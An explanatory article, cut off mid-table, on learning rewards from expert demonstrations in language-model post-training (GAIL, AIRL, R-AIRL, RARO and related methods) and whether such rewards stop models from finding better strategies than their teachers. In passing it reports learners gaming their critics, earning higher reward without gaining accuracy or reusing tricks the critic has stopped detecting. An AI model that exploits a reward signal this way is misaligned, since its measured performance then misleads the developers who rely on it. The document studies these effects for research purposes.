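# Rewards learned from expert reasoning, and whether they keep an AI from finding better strategies than its teachers'

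## Demonstrations, rewards and the claim of a ceiling

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict text. Developers then train them to give useful answers, in later stages called post-training. Much of the recent progress in reasoning comes from one kind of post-training, in which the model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This works well for arithmetic and computer code but not for analytical essays or research plans, because no program can check whether those are right.

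Such tasks often do have worked solutions by experts, and several research groups now infer a reward from those solutions and use it to train models. One argument against expecting too much of this is that a reward inferred only from what experts did should be highest when the model reasons as they do, so training would discourage any better strategy that the experts never used.

### One problem, two solutions

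One way to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 is to keep a running total: 1 + 2 = 3, 3 + 3 = 6, 6 + 4 = 10, and so on through 99 additions. Another is to pair numbers from the two ends: 1 + 100, 2 + 99, 3 + 98, and so on. Each of the 50 pairs adds up to 101, so the total is 50 × 101 = 5,050.

A language model writes its solution one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its policy is the rule that assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, a review of the field, put this in the vocabulary of decision problems: the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the new state is simply the old text with the token added. The steps that the model writes before its answer make up its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The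 probability of a whole trace y = (y₁, …, y_T) in reply to a problem x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Here π is the policy. A policy's leaning toward one strategy is just the higher probability it assigns to that strategy. A policy that assigns 98% probability to opening with "1 + 2" and 2% to opening with "1 + 100" will nearly always keep a running total.

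A reward is a number that measures how good an output is, and reinforcement learning (RL) changes the policy to raise the average reward of its outputs. The simplest reward is an outcome reward, which depends only on the result. It requires a verifier, a procedure that checks the result without reference to how an expert reached it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of summing the primes below 20. A short program extracts the model's final answer and returns 1 if it equals 77, "regardless of how the model arrived at it". For code, the verifier can be a set of tests that run the program on known inputs, so very different programs can earn the full reward. During training, the model samples many answers to many questions, and an update shifts the policy toward the correct ones. This process then repeats with the same questions, sometimes hundreds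 or thousands of times.

On the adding problem, a verifier gives a reward of 1 for the answer 5,050, whether the policy finds it by pairing or by keeping a running total. If pairing produces 5,050 more often, its average reward per attempt is higher, and RL tends to shift probability toward it, provided the policy tries pairing at all.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does without a reward. It starts from demonstrations, which are complete worked solutions, and whoever produced them is the demonstrator (also the expert, or the teacher). A demonstrator may be a person or another model. Training raises the probability that the policy assigns to each token of the demonstrations. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the objective as the average, over expert traces, of

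(1/T) Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where the y's are the expert's tokens. If every demonstrator kept a running total, this objective credits "1 + 2" and gives nothing to "1 + 100", although both lead to the right answer.

SFT has a known weakness even as a way of copying. During training the model continues text that experts wrote, but in use it continues its own. If it slips at the fortieth addition, it has a subtotal that appears in no demonstration, and it hasn't learned what to do from there. Sun and van der Schaar quote the standard result that if a policy errs at rate ε in the situations the expert visits, the bound on its expected number of mistakes over T steps grows as T²ε. If the expert also labels the situations the learner itself reaches, the bound grows only as Tε. For 99 additions and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bounds are roughly 10 mistakes and 0.1, ignoring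 constants. These are worst cases, but they explain the interest in methods that train a model on its own attempts.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is such a method. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Ordinary RL learns a policy from a given reward, whereas IRL first infers a reward under which the experts' behaviour is optimal and then runs RL on that reward. Ng and Russell justified the extra step by calling the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

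The thousand running totals fit more than one reward. One is "the last line should read 5,050", and another is "each line should add the next number to the previous subtotal". The demonstrations give no reason to prefer either, yet a learner that pairs the numbers earns full reward under the first and almost none under the second. Sun and van der Schaar point out more generally that IRL rewards are not unique, and that different assumptions produce different ones. Much of the argument about ceilings depends on which assumptions a method builds in.

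### Why infer a reward at all

For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the reward down directly. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses the example of driving, where it is hard to spell out how a driver should trade off the things that matter but much easier to demonstrate good driving.

The same problem is worse in language tasks. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) lists analytical writing, open-ended research and financial analysis as work that no verifier covers, because the criteria are hard to specify and acceptable answers vary widely. Lambert gives the example of a request to explain opportunity cost. A reply must be judged on its clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness, and there is no single correct answer to match it against.

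Developers can instead pay people to compare pairs of answers and train a reward model on the choices. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is standard practice, though Cai and colleagues point out that collecting the comparisons takes time and money. Sun and van der Schaar see an advantage in comparisons when no demonstrations exist yet, because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. But for many subjects, good answers already exist. Cai and colleagues mention highly upvoted replies on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Language models can also serve as the experts. One of the datasets that Fanconi and colleagues use consists of clinical reasoning that language models wrote and medical doctors checked.

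Fanconi and colleagues argue for going beyond SFT on the demonstrations because SFT provides no way to score a new attempt. A model that has strayed from the demonstrated path has no objective for comparing possible next steps. An inferred reward can score whatever the model writes, and developers can use it again after training to choose the best of several candidate answers.

### Three uses of demonstrations

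People who argue about expert data often confuse three roles that demonstrations can play in training. Only one of these roles makes matching the experts' behaviour the training objective.

A policy can first learn from demonstrations by SFT and then train by RL on a reward that does not depend on them. Developers usually do this because success is too rare to find by chance. A model that emits random symbols will practically never write 5,050, so a verifier returns zero every time and RL has nothing to reinforce. After some imitation, a fair share of attempts succeed and RL can begin to improve the policy. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, had what its developers call a "cold start". According to Lambert, it trained on more than 100,000 heavily filtered reasoning samples from an earlier model before the main run of RL. *The Blindfolded Controller* (Khan, Dixit and colleagues, 2026)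 applies the same method to control tasks such as landing a simulated spacecraft. Its policy first imitates a pretrained model that picks actions from a written description of the task, then trains on the environment's own reward without consulting that model again. The policy does not have to keep imitating the demonstrations during RL. The paper cites work showing that RL can even erase what a policy learned from them, in situations that the policy does not revisit early in the new training.

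As a restraint, demonstrations keep a hold on the policy throughout. The reward R still comes from elsewhere, but training subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a fixed reference policy, typically the model as it stood after SFT:

maximise E[R(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log π(y) − log π_ref(y) over the policy's own outputs. It grows when the policy favours outputs the reference would rarely produce, and β sets how heavily this is penalised. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert gives the best policy's probability for each output as its probability under the reference multiplied by exp(R/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

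The adding problem shows how much the best policy depends on β. Suppose the reference keeps a running total 98% of the time and pairs 2% of the time, and that running totals come out right in 91% of attempts and pairing in 99%. Suppose also that the learner can change only how often it uses each method, not how carefully it works. With β at 0.05, the best policy uses pairing about 9% of the time. With β at 0.01, it uses pairing about 98% of the time. If the reference never paired, the best policy would never pair at any positive β, because its probability of pairing is a multiple of the reference's, which would be zero. Lambert reports that many recipes for reasoning models now drop the penalty for departing from the reference, and that the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K2 to K3 do without it.

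Finally, the reward can come from demonstrations alone, which is what "imitation-derived reward" means here. There is no verifier and nobody has compared answers, so the demonstrations are the only information about what is good. In Cai and colleagues' method, RARO, a single language model acts as both policy and critic. The policy writes answers, and the critic tries to distinguish them from the expert's. The policy earns its reward when the critic misclassifies its answer as the expert's. Fanconi and colleagues' method, R-AIRL, trains a critic to score the reasoning trace token by token.

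A single training run can combine these roles. In ordinary RLHF, human-written examples supply both the starting point and the reference policy, and the reward comes from people's comparisons of outputs. RARO adds a KL penalty to its imitation-derived reward. Fanconi and colleagues describe hybrids that add a critic's score to a verifier's. These hybrids fall outside the definition because the verifier adds information that the demonstrations lack.

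### The claim, and its two halves

The claim concerns demonstrations used as the reward itself. Here J(π) is the score that a hypothetical perfect verifier would give a policy π, π_E is the demonstrators' policy, and r is the reward derived from imitation. The claim is that no policy earns a higher average r than π_E, so training on r draws the learner toward π_E and keeps it there, even when another policy has a higher J.

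Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues wrote in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the 2017 paper on the Go program AlphaGo Zero, that expert data "may impose a ceiling on the performance" of systems that learn to replicate experts' decisions. Silver and Sutton's 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expresses a similar worry about human judges rather than human examples. It argues that an agent whose reward depends on an expert's opinion of its actions "cannot discover better strategies that are underappreciated by the human".

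The claim of a ceiling contains two separate claims, one about performance and one about strategies. The score ceiling is the claim that the learner cannot perform better than its demonstrators, so J(π) ≤ J(π_E) when training ends. The strategy ceiling is the claim that the learner cannot settle on approaches its demonstrators do not use, so if π_E gives a strategy no probability, the trained policy gives it almost none.

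Suppose every demonstrator keeps a running total and makes a mistake in one of every thousand additions, on average. The chance of completing all 99 additions without a mistake is 0.999⁹⁹, or about 91%. Now suppose there are four learners.

| Learner | Method | Correct answers | Score ceiling | Strategy ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful copy | Running total, one slip in 1,000 additions | 91% | Holds | Holds |
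| Careful copy | Running total, one slip in 10,000 additions | 99% | Broken | Holds |
| Clumsy innovator | Pairing, but miscounts the pairs one time in ten | 90% | Holds | Broken |
| Skilled innovator | Pairing, with few miscounts | 99% | Broken | Broken |

A model that uses only its teachers' strategies can outscore all of them by applying those strategies more carefully, so a higher score does not refute the strategy ceiling. A model can also find a method that none of its teachers used but still apply it too clumsily to outscore them, which is why unfamiliar reasoning does not refute the score ceiling.

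Both halves of the claim need qualification. When there are many demonstrators, J(π_E) is their average, so a learner can beat it while trailing the best of them. The strategy ceiling depends on how finely one divides strategies. Pairing is plainly a different method from the running total, but a learner that adds the numbers in blocks of ten and then sums the blocks could be seen as using either a new strategy or a tidier running total. The word "settle" matters too, because a learner that samples at random will sometimes produce "1 + 100". The strategy ceiling allows for that, but rules out a reward that makes the learner do it again.

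## How a reward is built from expert reasoning

Most methods for turning demonstrations into a reward, including RARO and R-AIRL, are based on the contest between learner and critic that Ho and Ermon introduced in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL, 2016). Training alternates between two steps. First, the learner attempts a batch of problems, and the critic learns to distinguish those attempts from the experts' solutions. Then RL updates the learner's policy, using the critic's output as the reward. The new policy's attempts are harder to distinguish from the experts' solutions, so the critic trains on them and the cycle repeats.

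Suppose that 98% of the experts' solutions to the adding problem keep a running total and 2% pair the numbers, while the learner uses each method half the time. Let p_E(y) be the probability that an expert writes trace y, and π(y) the probability that the learner does. Given an even mixture of the two, the best possible critic labels y as expert work with probability

D(y) = p_E(y) / (p_E(y) + π(y))

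A common reward is log D(y) − log(1 − D(y)), which simplifies to log p_E(y) − log π(y). If the traces differ only in method, a running total gets a reward of log(0.98/0.50), or about 0.67, and pairing gets log(0.02/0.50), or about −3.2, although both give 5,050. RL therefore moves the learner toward running totals. Once the learner also uses them 98% of the time, both rewards are zero and the critic can do no better than chance.

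A critic that can only guess at random has no further use, so Fu, Luo and Levine designed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL, 2018) to produce a reward that developers can reuse. The critic's output at each step is D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π), where f is a learned score and π is the learner's probability of taking that step. Fu and colleagues keep f as the reward when training ends. In the adding example, f would settle near the logarithm of the experts' probability for each method, which is −0.02 for the running total and −3.9 for pairing.

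Neither method specifies which features the critic should judge. If the experts number their steps and the learner doesn't, the critic can distinguish them by the numbering alone, and the learner earns a reward for numbering its steps. The result therefore depends heavily on the reward's anchor, which is the part of a demonstration the learner is rewarded for matching. The anchor can be the expert's path (the steps taken), answer, or style (wording, layout and length). A path anchor penalises pairing even when it works, an answer anchor accepts pairing if the total is right, and a style anchor penalises correct work that looks unfamiliar.

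### Sorting traces by their answers

Fanconi and colleagues built R-AIRL to keep the critic from relying on style. It uses AIRL's alternating training, with an ordinary classifier as the critic. The main change is in the critic's training examples. In the plain scheme, every expert trace is a positive example and every learner trace is a negative one. In R-AIRL, a learner trace also counts as positive if its final answer matches the expert's. The negatives are learner traces with a different answer and copies of expert traces with errors added.

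The method of adding errors depends on the subject. For arithmetic, a program flips plus and minus signs, shifts numbers by small random amounts, or swaps the final answer with an earlier result. For medical and general science questions, ChatGPT-5.2 writes a plausible argument for each wrong option, in the same format as the correct argument.

As a result, some negative examples are in the expert's style and some positive examples are in the learner's, so style is a poor guide to the label. Method is a poor guide too. In the adding problem, a pairing solution that ends in 5,050 is a positive example, while a running total with a corrupted subtotal is a negative one.

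The critic estimates the probability that each token belongs to the positive class, and the token's reward is the log-odds of that probability. Fanconi and colleagues tried three scoring densities. The critic trains on and scores only the last token of a trace in the sparse version, every fifteenth token in the interval version, and every token in the dense version. Tokens without their own score take the score of the next token that has one.

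The learner writes eight traces for each problem, and training compares their average scores. Training makes every token in an above-average trace more likely and every token in a below-average trace less likely. The dense version changes how the critic arrives at a trace's score, but it still doesn't reward tokens separately.

Fanconi and colleagues tested the method on three open models, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family. They used GSM8K (school arithmetic problems with solutions written by people), MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects) and MedReason (which draws on medical examinations). The table gives the percentage of correct first attempts after SFT, after R-AIRL with the sparse reward, and after RL with a true outcome reward.

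| Dataset | Model | SFT | R-AIRL, sparse | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
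| MedReason | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 82.8 |
| MedReason | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 71.8 |

R-AIRL beats SFT in seven of the nine settings, but the solid evidence of improvement comes from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, where it gains about 14 to 16 points. Elsewhere the sparse reward gains at most 1.7 points, within the margin of error of roughly two points on each figure. On harder problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, Qwen3-4B stayed below 5% with either method.

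Denser rewards were less stable. With the dense reward, Qwen2.5-7B scored 38.4% on GSM8K, far below SFT, although Qwen3-4B reached 89.6%. Fanconi and colleagues attribute the instability to the critic misjudging individual tokens, which adds noise to the reward. In some runs, the learner kept earning higher rewards from the critic without becoming more accurate.

When the critic learned only to separate expert traces from learner traces, without sorting them by answer, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, got 31% on GSM8K. It got 56% when learner traces that reached the expert's answer counted as positive examples. Adding corrupted traces hardly changed that accuracy, but it improved the critic. The correlation between a trace's reward and its correctness was 0.18 under plain separation, 0.47 with answer agreement, and 0.54 with answer agreement and all the corruptions. The corruptions also cut the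 reward's correlation with formatting from 0.28 to 0.11.

This is good evidence that a plain critic mostly learns style. It also makes R-AIRL's success harder to credit to the experts' reasoning. The GSM8K demonstrations end in the official answers, so checking whether a trace agrees with the expert amounts to marking it against an answer key. R-AIRL has no external verifier, but on problems like these the expert's answer serves the same purpose. On an essay question, no two good answers would match word for word, so traces couldn't be sorted by whether they match the expert's answer.

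Fanconi and colleagues have some evidence that the critic's score responds to the reasoning itself. They took correct GSM8K traces, altered one number or operator in each, and found where the critic's score dropped most from one token to the next. With the interval reward on Llama3.1-8B, this drop came within seven tokens of the error in 86.1% of cases, about 30 percentage points above chance. But the altered traces closely resemble the corrupted ones in the critic's training data, so the test doesn't show that the critic could score an unfamiliar argument correctly.

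*rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts traces in a similar way but uses a real verifier. Its expert traces come from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved each of 14,000 mathematics and coding problems four times. A reward model learns to give high scores to these traces and the learner's correct ones, and low scores to the learner's failed ones. Training gives extra weight to failed traces that score highly but that the learner seldom writes, which corrects for the learner not yet being the best policy under the current reward.

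In the main experiments, the learned reward only supplements a much larger reward for correct answers. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 33.5% over five mathematics benchmarks with both rewards, against 31.7% with the verifier's reward alone. When Wu and colleagues stopped counting the learner's correct traces as expert work, the average fell to 31.7%. The difference is small, and much of it comes from AIME 2024, a contest of 30 problems. In a separate run they removed the correct-answer term from the policy's reward, and accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, still rose by 13.6% over the untrained model. SFT on Claude's traces lowered the five-benchmark average from the untrained model's 28.4% to 20.6%. So training with the learned reward drew something useful from the traces that copying them word for word did not, though a verifier again helped decide what counted as expert work.

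### Comparing answers and ignoring the reasoning

RARO, the method of Cai and colleagues, builds its reward without the expert's reasoning. Its demonstrations contain only questions and their answers. The learner writes a reasoning trace and then an answer, but the critic receives only the answer.

The aim behind this is to make the expert's answer as probable as possible, whatever reasoning leads to it. Written out, that probability is a sum over every trace z that the learner might write before the answer a:

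π(a | q) = Σ_z π(a, z | q)

The sum has far too many terms to compute. Cai and colleagues show that one can approach the same goal by training a reward to give higher scores to the expert's answers and lower scores to the learner's, while the learner trains on that reward.

The first version of RARO used a critic that judged one answer at a time, as in GAIL. As the learner improved, the critic became erratic because it had nothing to compare each answer against and ended up guessing, which gave the learner random rewards. In the later version, the critic receives both the expert's and the learner's answers to the same question. It writes out its reasoning about them, then picks one or declares a tie.

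The critic earns 1 for naming the expert's answer, 0 for naming the learner's and, in the mathematics tasks, 0.55 for declaring a tie. Naming an answer therefore earns more on average than a tie only when the critic has a better than 55% chance of picking the expert's. With a 52% chance, for example, naming one earns 0.52 on average, less than the 0.55 for a tie. The learner earns 1 when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, 0.6 for a tie, and 0 when the critic is right. In one experiment the critic settled into declaring ties in around 70% of cases.

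Half of the critic's practice pairs come from earlier in training, because otherwise the learner can return to old tricks that the critic no longer detects. Without these older answers, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 35.4% on DeepMath, a broad collection of mathematics problems, compared with 41.3% for the full method. Removing the critic's written reasoning lowered the score to 35.9%, because the critic then rated every pair a tie, which gave the learner no signal to learn from.

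Cai and colleagues compared models trained with RARO to the same models trained in other ways. In Countdown, the model must combine four whole numbers to make 24. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each model, with its size in billions of parameters (B).

| Task and model size | Untrained | SFT | RARO | RL with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
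| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6 | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.4 | 39.0 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2 | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |

RARO comes within about three points of the verifier-trained model on Countdown but trails it by seven to ten on DeepMath, probably because DeepMath answers are harder for the critic to check. The critic only has to do the arithmetic to check a Countdown answer, but it often has to solve the whole problem to check a DeepMath one. After training, the critic can also pick the best of several attempts by running a knockout tournament. With that help, RARO reached 75.0% on Countdown, compared with 71.0% for the verifier-trained model under the same settings.

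The learner's reasoning on Countdown looks like trial and error. In one example it tries twenty combinations of 19, 11, 48 and 6, marking each as too high or too low, before arriving at 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)). The SFT model shows no such search, and the demonstrations contained no examples of it. The reward did not discourage the search because the critic never receives the reasoning trace.

We can't tell from these scores whether a learner is limited to its demonstrator's score. GPT-5 was the demonstrator for Countdown, and Cai and colleagues discarded every problem it failed to solve. GPT-5 therefore scores 100% on the remaining problems, and no learner could have scored higher.

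The critic trains on the demonstrations, but much of its ability to tell a right answer from a wrong one was there before training started. For mathematics, it is instructed to work out which of two answers is correct. In one example, it evaluates (45 − 23) + (20 / 10), gets 24, and accepts that answer over one that comes to 87. It can do this because it is a language model that could already do arithmetic.

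This helps correct answers that differ from the expert's. If the learner makes 24 in another way, a critic that only checks the arithmetic will find both answers correct and declare a tie. But the critic is trained with a reward for identifying the expert's answer, not for judging correctness. If GPT-5 tended to put the largest number first, the critic could learn to recognize its answers by that habit, and correct answers written differently would start to lose reward.

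The problem is worse for poetry, where there is no correct answer to check. Cai and colleagues took about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation and had GPT-5 write a prompt for each. With GPT-5 as the judge, the 7B model's poems beat the originals in 25.0% of comparisons, compared with 5.9% after SFT. The model still usually lost, but the gain suggests that the critic rewards more than surface imitation. Human readers might rank the poems differently.

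The critic is told to pick the better poem, but it gets no reward for picking the learner's, even when the learner's is better. At first, it might still pick an unusually good poem by the learner, which would then earn the full reward. But if the learner kept writing such poems, the critic would learn to tell them apart from the experts' by their quality and mark them down.

### Paying for each of the expert's steps

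Some methods dispense with the critic and compare the learner's work with the expert's directly. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this one step at a time, on problems that are too hard for the learner to solve by chance. A stronger model writes solutions, which the method divides into steps. At each step the learner first reasons in its own words and then writes down what it would do next. The reasoning earns nothing. The step itself earns

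R = 2M / T

where M is the amount of text that the learner's step shares with the expert's, in the same order, and T is the combined length of the two steps. Identical steps score 1, and steps with nothing in common score 0.

In the adding problem, the expert's first step is "1 + 2 = 3". A learner that uses the better method of pairing numbers correctly writes "1 + 100 = 101". If every number and symbol counts as one unit, this step shares three of its five units with the expert's, so it earns 2 × 3 / 10 = 0.6. A learner that incorrectly writes "1 + 2 = 4" shares four units and earns a higher reward of 0.8.

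Rewarding attempts for resembling the expert's gives the learner a usable signal while a verifier would still be returning only zeros, because one attempt nearly always resembles the expert's more than another. However, this reward ties the learner strictly to the expert's path, since the learner can reason freely but must still take the same actions as the expert.

*DeepTool* (2026) applies the same idea to models that use tools, such as a program that runs code. The reward again compares the learner's action with the expert's and doesn't score the reasoning. Each exercise starts from the expert's own earlier steps, so an early mistake by the learner doesn't carry over into later exercises, but the learner also never finds out where a different first step would have led. For example, if the learner starts by pairing numbers when the expert kept a running total, the next exercise still continues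 from the expert's running total.

### Paying for the likelihood of the expert's answer

Another direct method leaves the path alone. The learner writes a reasoning trace z, and then, instead of letting it answer, training measures how probable the expert's answer a* would be as the next thing it wrote:

R = log π(a* | q, z)

A reasoning trace gets a higher reward if it makes the learner more likely to give the expert's answer. Suppose the problem is to add the numbers from 1 to 100, and the expert's answer is 5,050. If the learner would write 5,050 with probability 95% after a correct trace and 1% after a trace with a slip, the rewards are about −0.05 and −4.6, the natural logarithms of those probabilities. The reward is the same whether the correct trace uses a running total or pairs the numbers.

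Cai and colleagues compared RARO with two versions of this reward, one using the log-probability and the other an average per token. They credit the idea to Zhou and colleagues and to Gurung and Lapata. The better version came second to RARO on DeepMath, scoring 49.3% with the 7B model. On Countdown it scored 2.2%, barely above the untrained model's 2.0%. On poetry it won 3.9% of comparisons with the expert's poem, fewer than SFT did.

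Cai and colleagues suspect that the untrained model was too weak on Countdown to write traces that changed the probabilities informatively. The form of the answer may matter as well. A DeepMath problem usually has one short answer, so a sound trace makes the expert's answer likely. But a Countdown problem can have several correct expressions, and a trace that leads to a different one makes the expert's expression less likely. The reward depends on the exact wording of the expert's answer, so for a poem, reasoning strangely scores well if it would lead the learner to write that very poem.

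*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (October 2026) starts from the same kind of data but works backward from the answer. A second model receives the question and the answer and writes reasoning that the first model might have used to connect them. The first model then learns from this reasoning by SFT. This avoids many failed attempts, and the second model can suggest reasoning for problems that the first never solves by itself. It can also help check whether an answer is correct. Because a model writes the reasoning, the expert's own reasoning is again not used. A wrong answer from an expert would be a serious problem, though, because the second model would write arguments for it.

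### Reading a reward from the fine-tuned model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can itself supply a reward. A model that has learned to predict what experts write assigns high probability to text like theirs, so its probabilities can score a new attempt. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) gives this a theoretical basis by proving that SFT on tokens is equivalent to a special case of inverse reinforcement learning. In its analysis, the model's log-probability for a token equals a reward for that token plus a term that cancels out over the whole text.

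Using the log-probabilities as they stand causes a practical problem. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so every extra token tends to lower the total and the shortest answers win. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probability from a copy of the model saved halfway through SFT:

r = log π_SFT(token | text so far) − log π_half(token | text so far)

The reward is positive for tokens that became more likely in the second half of training and negative for those that became less likely. Suppose the halfway model opens with a running total 90% of the time and with pairing 10% of the time, while the finished model opens with a running total 98% of the time and with pairing 2%. Opening with a running total then gets a reward of log(0.98/0.90), about 0.09, and opening with pairing gets log(0.02/0.10), about −1.6. RL with this reward pushes the model further in the direction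 SFT was moving it.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with an arithmetic problem about overtime pay. When they changed the correct multiplier of 1.2 to 2.2, the wrong digit got a low reward, while the rewards for most of the surrounding tokens stayed the same. They also trained four models on 100,000 demonstrations and had GPT-4o compare the results with those from SFT alone. On three sets of general instructions, the models with the extra RL won between 55% and 67% of comparisons. Without the halfway copy, nearly all the win rates fell below 50%.

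So a set of demonstrations can teach a model more than it learns from one round of SFT. But the comparison was with the SFT model, not with the experts who wrote the demonstrations, and the tasks weren't tests of reasoning. The reward is anchored to both the experts' path and their style. It scores every token of a new attempt by how much SFT raised or lowered that token's probability, including tokens that only affect tone or layout.

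Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, extend the argument to any model that has learned to predict the next token, including one that has only been pretrained on general text. They prove that RL on such a reward can make the learner's errors grow linearly with the length of the answer instead of quadratically. An expert's corrections would bring the same improvement to a learner that strays from the demonstrated path. The improvement makes the learner more reliable at following whatever text it learned from.

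### Which correct solutions lose reward

In the adding problem, an alternative solution reaches the same answer as the expert's by different steps. In Countdown, the answer can also differ from the expert's and still be correct. The table shows how each reward treats these alternative solutions.

| Reward | Anchor | Correct solutions that lose reward |
|---|---|---|
| Plain critic, as in GAIL | Path and style | Any that the critic can tell from the experts' |
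| R-AIRL | Answer, with some path and style left in the critic's scores | Those with a different answer, including a right answer where the expert was wrong |
| rePIRL | Path and style, with a verifier deciding which learner traces count as expert work | Those with reasoning that the reward model scores poorly; in the main version the outcome reward makes up for most of this |
| RARO | Answer; for a poem, the whole text | Those with an answer in a form that gives away the learner |
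| Step similarity | Path | Those that take different steps, such as pairing |
| Likelihood of the expert's answer | Answer, in its exact wording | Those that lead to another correct answer, such as a different way to make 24 |
| Fine-tuned model's probabilities | Path and style | Those with steps or wording that SFT made less likely |

Some rewards learned from demonstrations don't penalise new strategies. When the reward is based on the expert's short answer, the learner can use any reasoning to reach it. The limit on finding better strategies than the expert's applies fully only when the reward scores the reasoning, either directly or through a critic that can read it.

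Answer anchors work best on problems where they are hardly needed, because if an answer is short enough to compare with the expert's, a program can usually mark it against a key. An essay or a research plan has no short answer separate from its argument, so requiring the learner to match the expert's answer means requiring it to match the expert's argument too. RARO's poems are the only test here on work of that kind.

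A critic might solve this if it could recognise a sound step that no expert would have taken. *Verify to Amplify* (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, examines how a model could learn to check reasoning step by step, rejecting faulty steps and accepting correct ones. The paper proves that a fixed set of expert demonstrations cannot, in general, give the guarantees on both counts that are possible when the checker can query an expert about new steps as they come up. Demonstrations show which steps the experts took, but not which other steps would have been just as good, and a critic would need that information to score pairing fairly.

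## Why the reward is highest at the demonstrator

A critic that reads the whole trace can penalise any solution the experts would not have written. If the critic is ideal, the learner's average reward is highest when it copies the experts exactly, which can be proved in a few lines of algebra. Below, p(y) is the probability that an expert produces attempt y (a complete trace with its answer), and q(y) is the probability that the learner does.

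### The ideal critic and its reward

The proof starts from a result about generating images. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained one network to produce fake images and a second to tell them from real ones. They worked out what the best possible second network would output, and the same reasoning applies to a critic of reasoning traces.

The critic receives expert and learner attempts in equal numbers. D(y) is the probability it gives to y being an expert's, and its training score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. Attempt y therefore contributes, apart from a constant factor,

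p(y) log D(y) + q(y) log(1 − D(y))

Raising D(y) increases the first term and decreases the second. The two effects balance where p(y)/D(y) = q(y)/(1 − D(y)), which gives the ideal critic's formula, D(y) = p(y) / (p(y) + q(y)).

AIRL's reward, log D(y) − log(1 − D(y)), then equals log(p(y)/q(y)). Its average over the learner's own attempts is

Σ q(y) log(p(y)/q(y)) = −KL(q ‖ p)

*A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) uses this identity to show that AIRL minimises the KL divergence from learner to expert. AIRL is in effect RLHF's KL penalty with the experts as the reference and no other reward to offset it.

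A KL divergence is never negative, because log x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. If we substitute p(y)/q(y) for x, we find that the average reward is at most Σ q(y) (p(y)/q(y) − 1). This is the sum of the p's minus the sum of the q's, which is at most zero because each set of probabilities adds up to one. So the best possible average reward is zero, and the learner gets it only if p(y) = q(y) for every attempt.

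The reward contains q, so it changes whenever the policy does. RL treats the critic's scores as fixed during each update, but a small enough update still moves the policy toward the experts. The term RL leaves out is the average change in log q(y), which is zero because the learner's probabilities always add up to one. Ghasemipour and colleagues adapt Goodfellow's convergence proof to show that if the critic reaches its optimum in every round, training ends with the learner's behaviour distributed exactly like the experts'.

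SFT has the same optimum, so the advantage of a critic is in helping the model reach it. On a simulated running robot with only four demonstrations, Ghasemipour and colleagues found that AIRL scored 8,043 and plain imitation scored −62. They attribute the gap to AIRL matching both the expert's actions and the situations the expert gets into, while plain imitation matches only the actions.

### Three correct methods

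Suppose three methods, A, B and C, all correctly solve the same kind of problem. Experts nearly always use A or B, but the learner has also learned C and uses it a tenth of the time. The table gives the ideal critic's output and three possible rewards. The GAIL column uses log ½(1 + p/q), the form given in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025).

| Method | Experts' use | Learner's use | Critic's D | AIRL reward | GAIL reward | Outcome reward |
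|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.800 | 0.6 | 0.57 | +0.29 | +0.15 | 1 |
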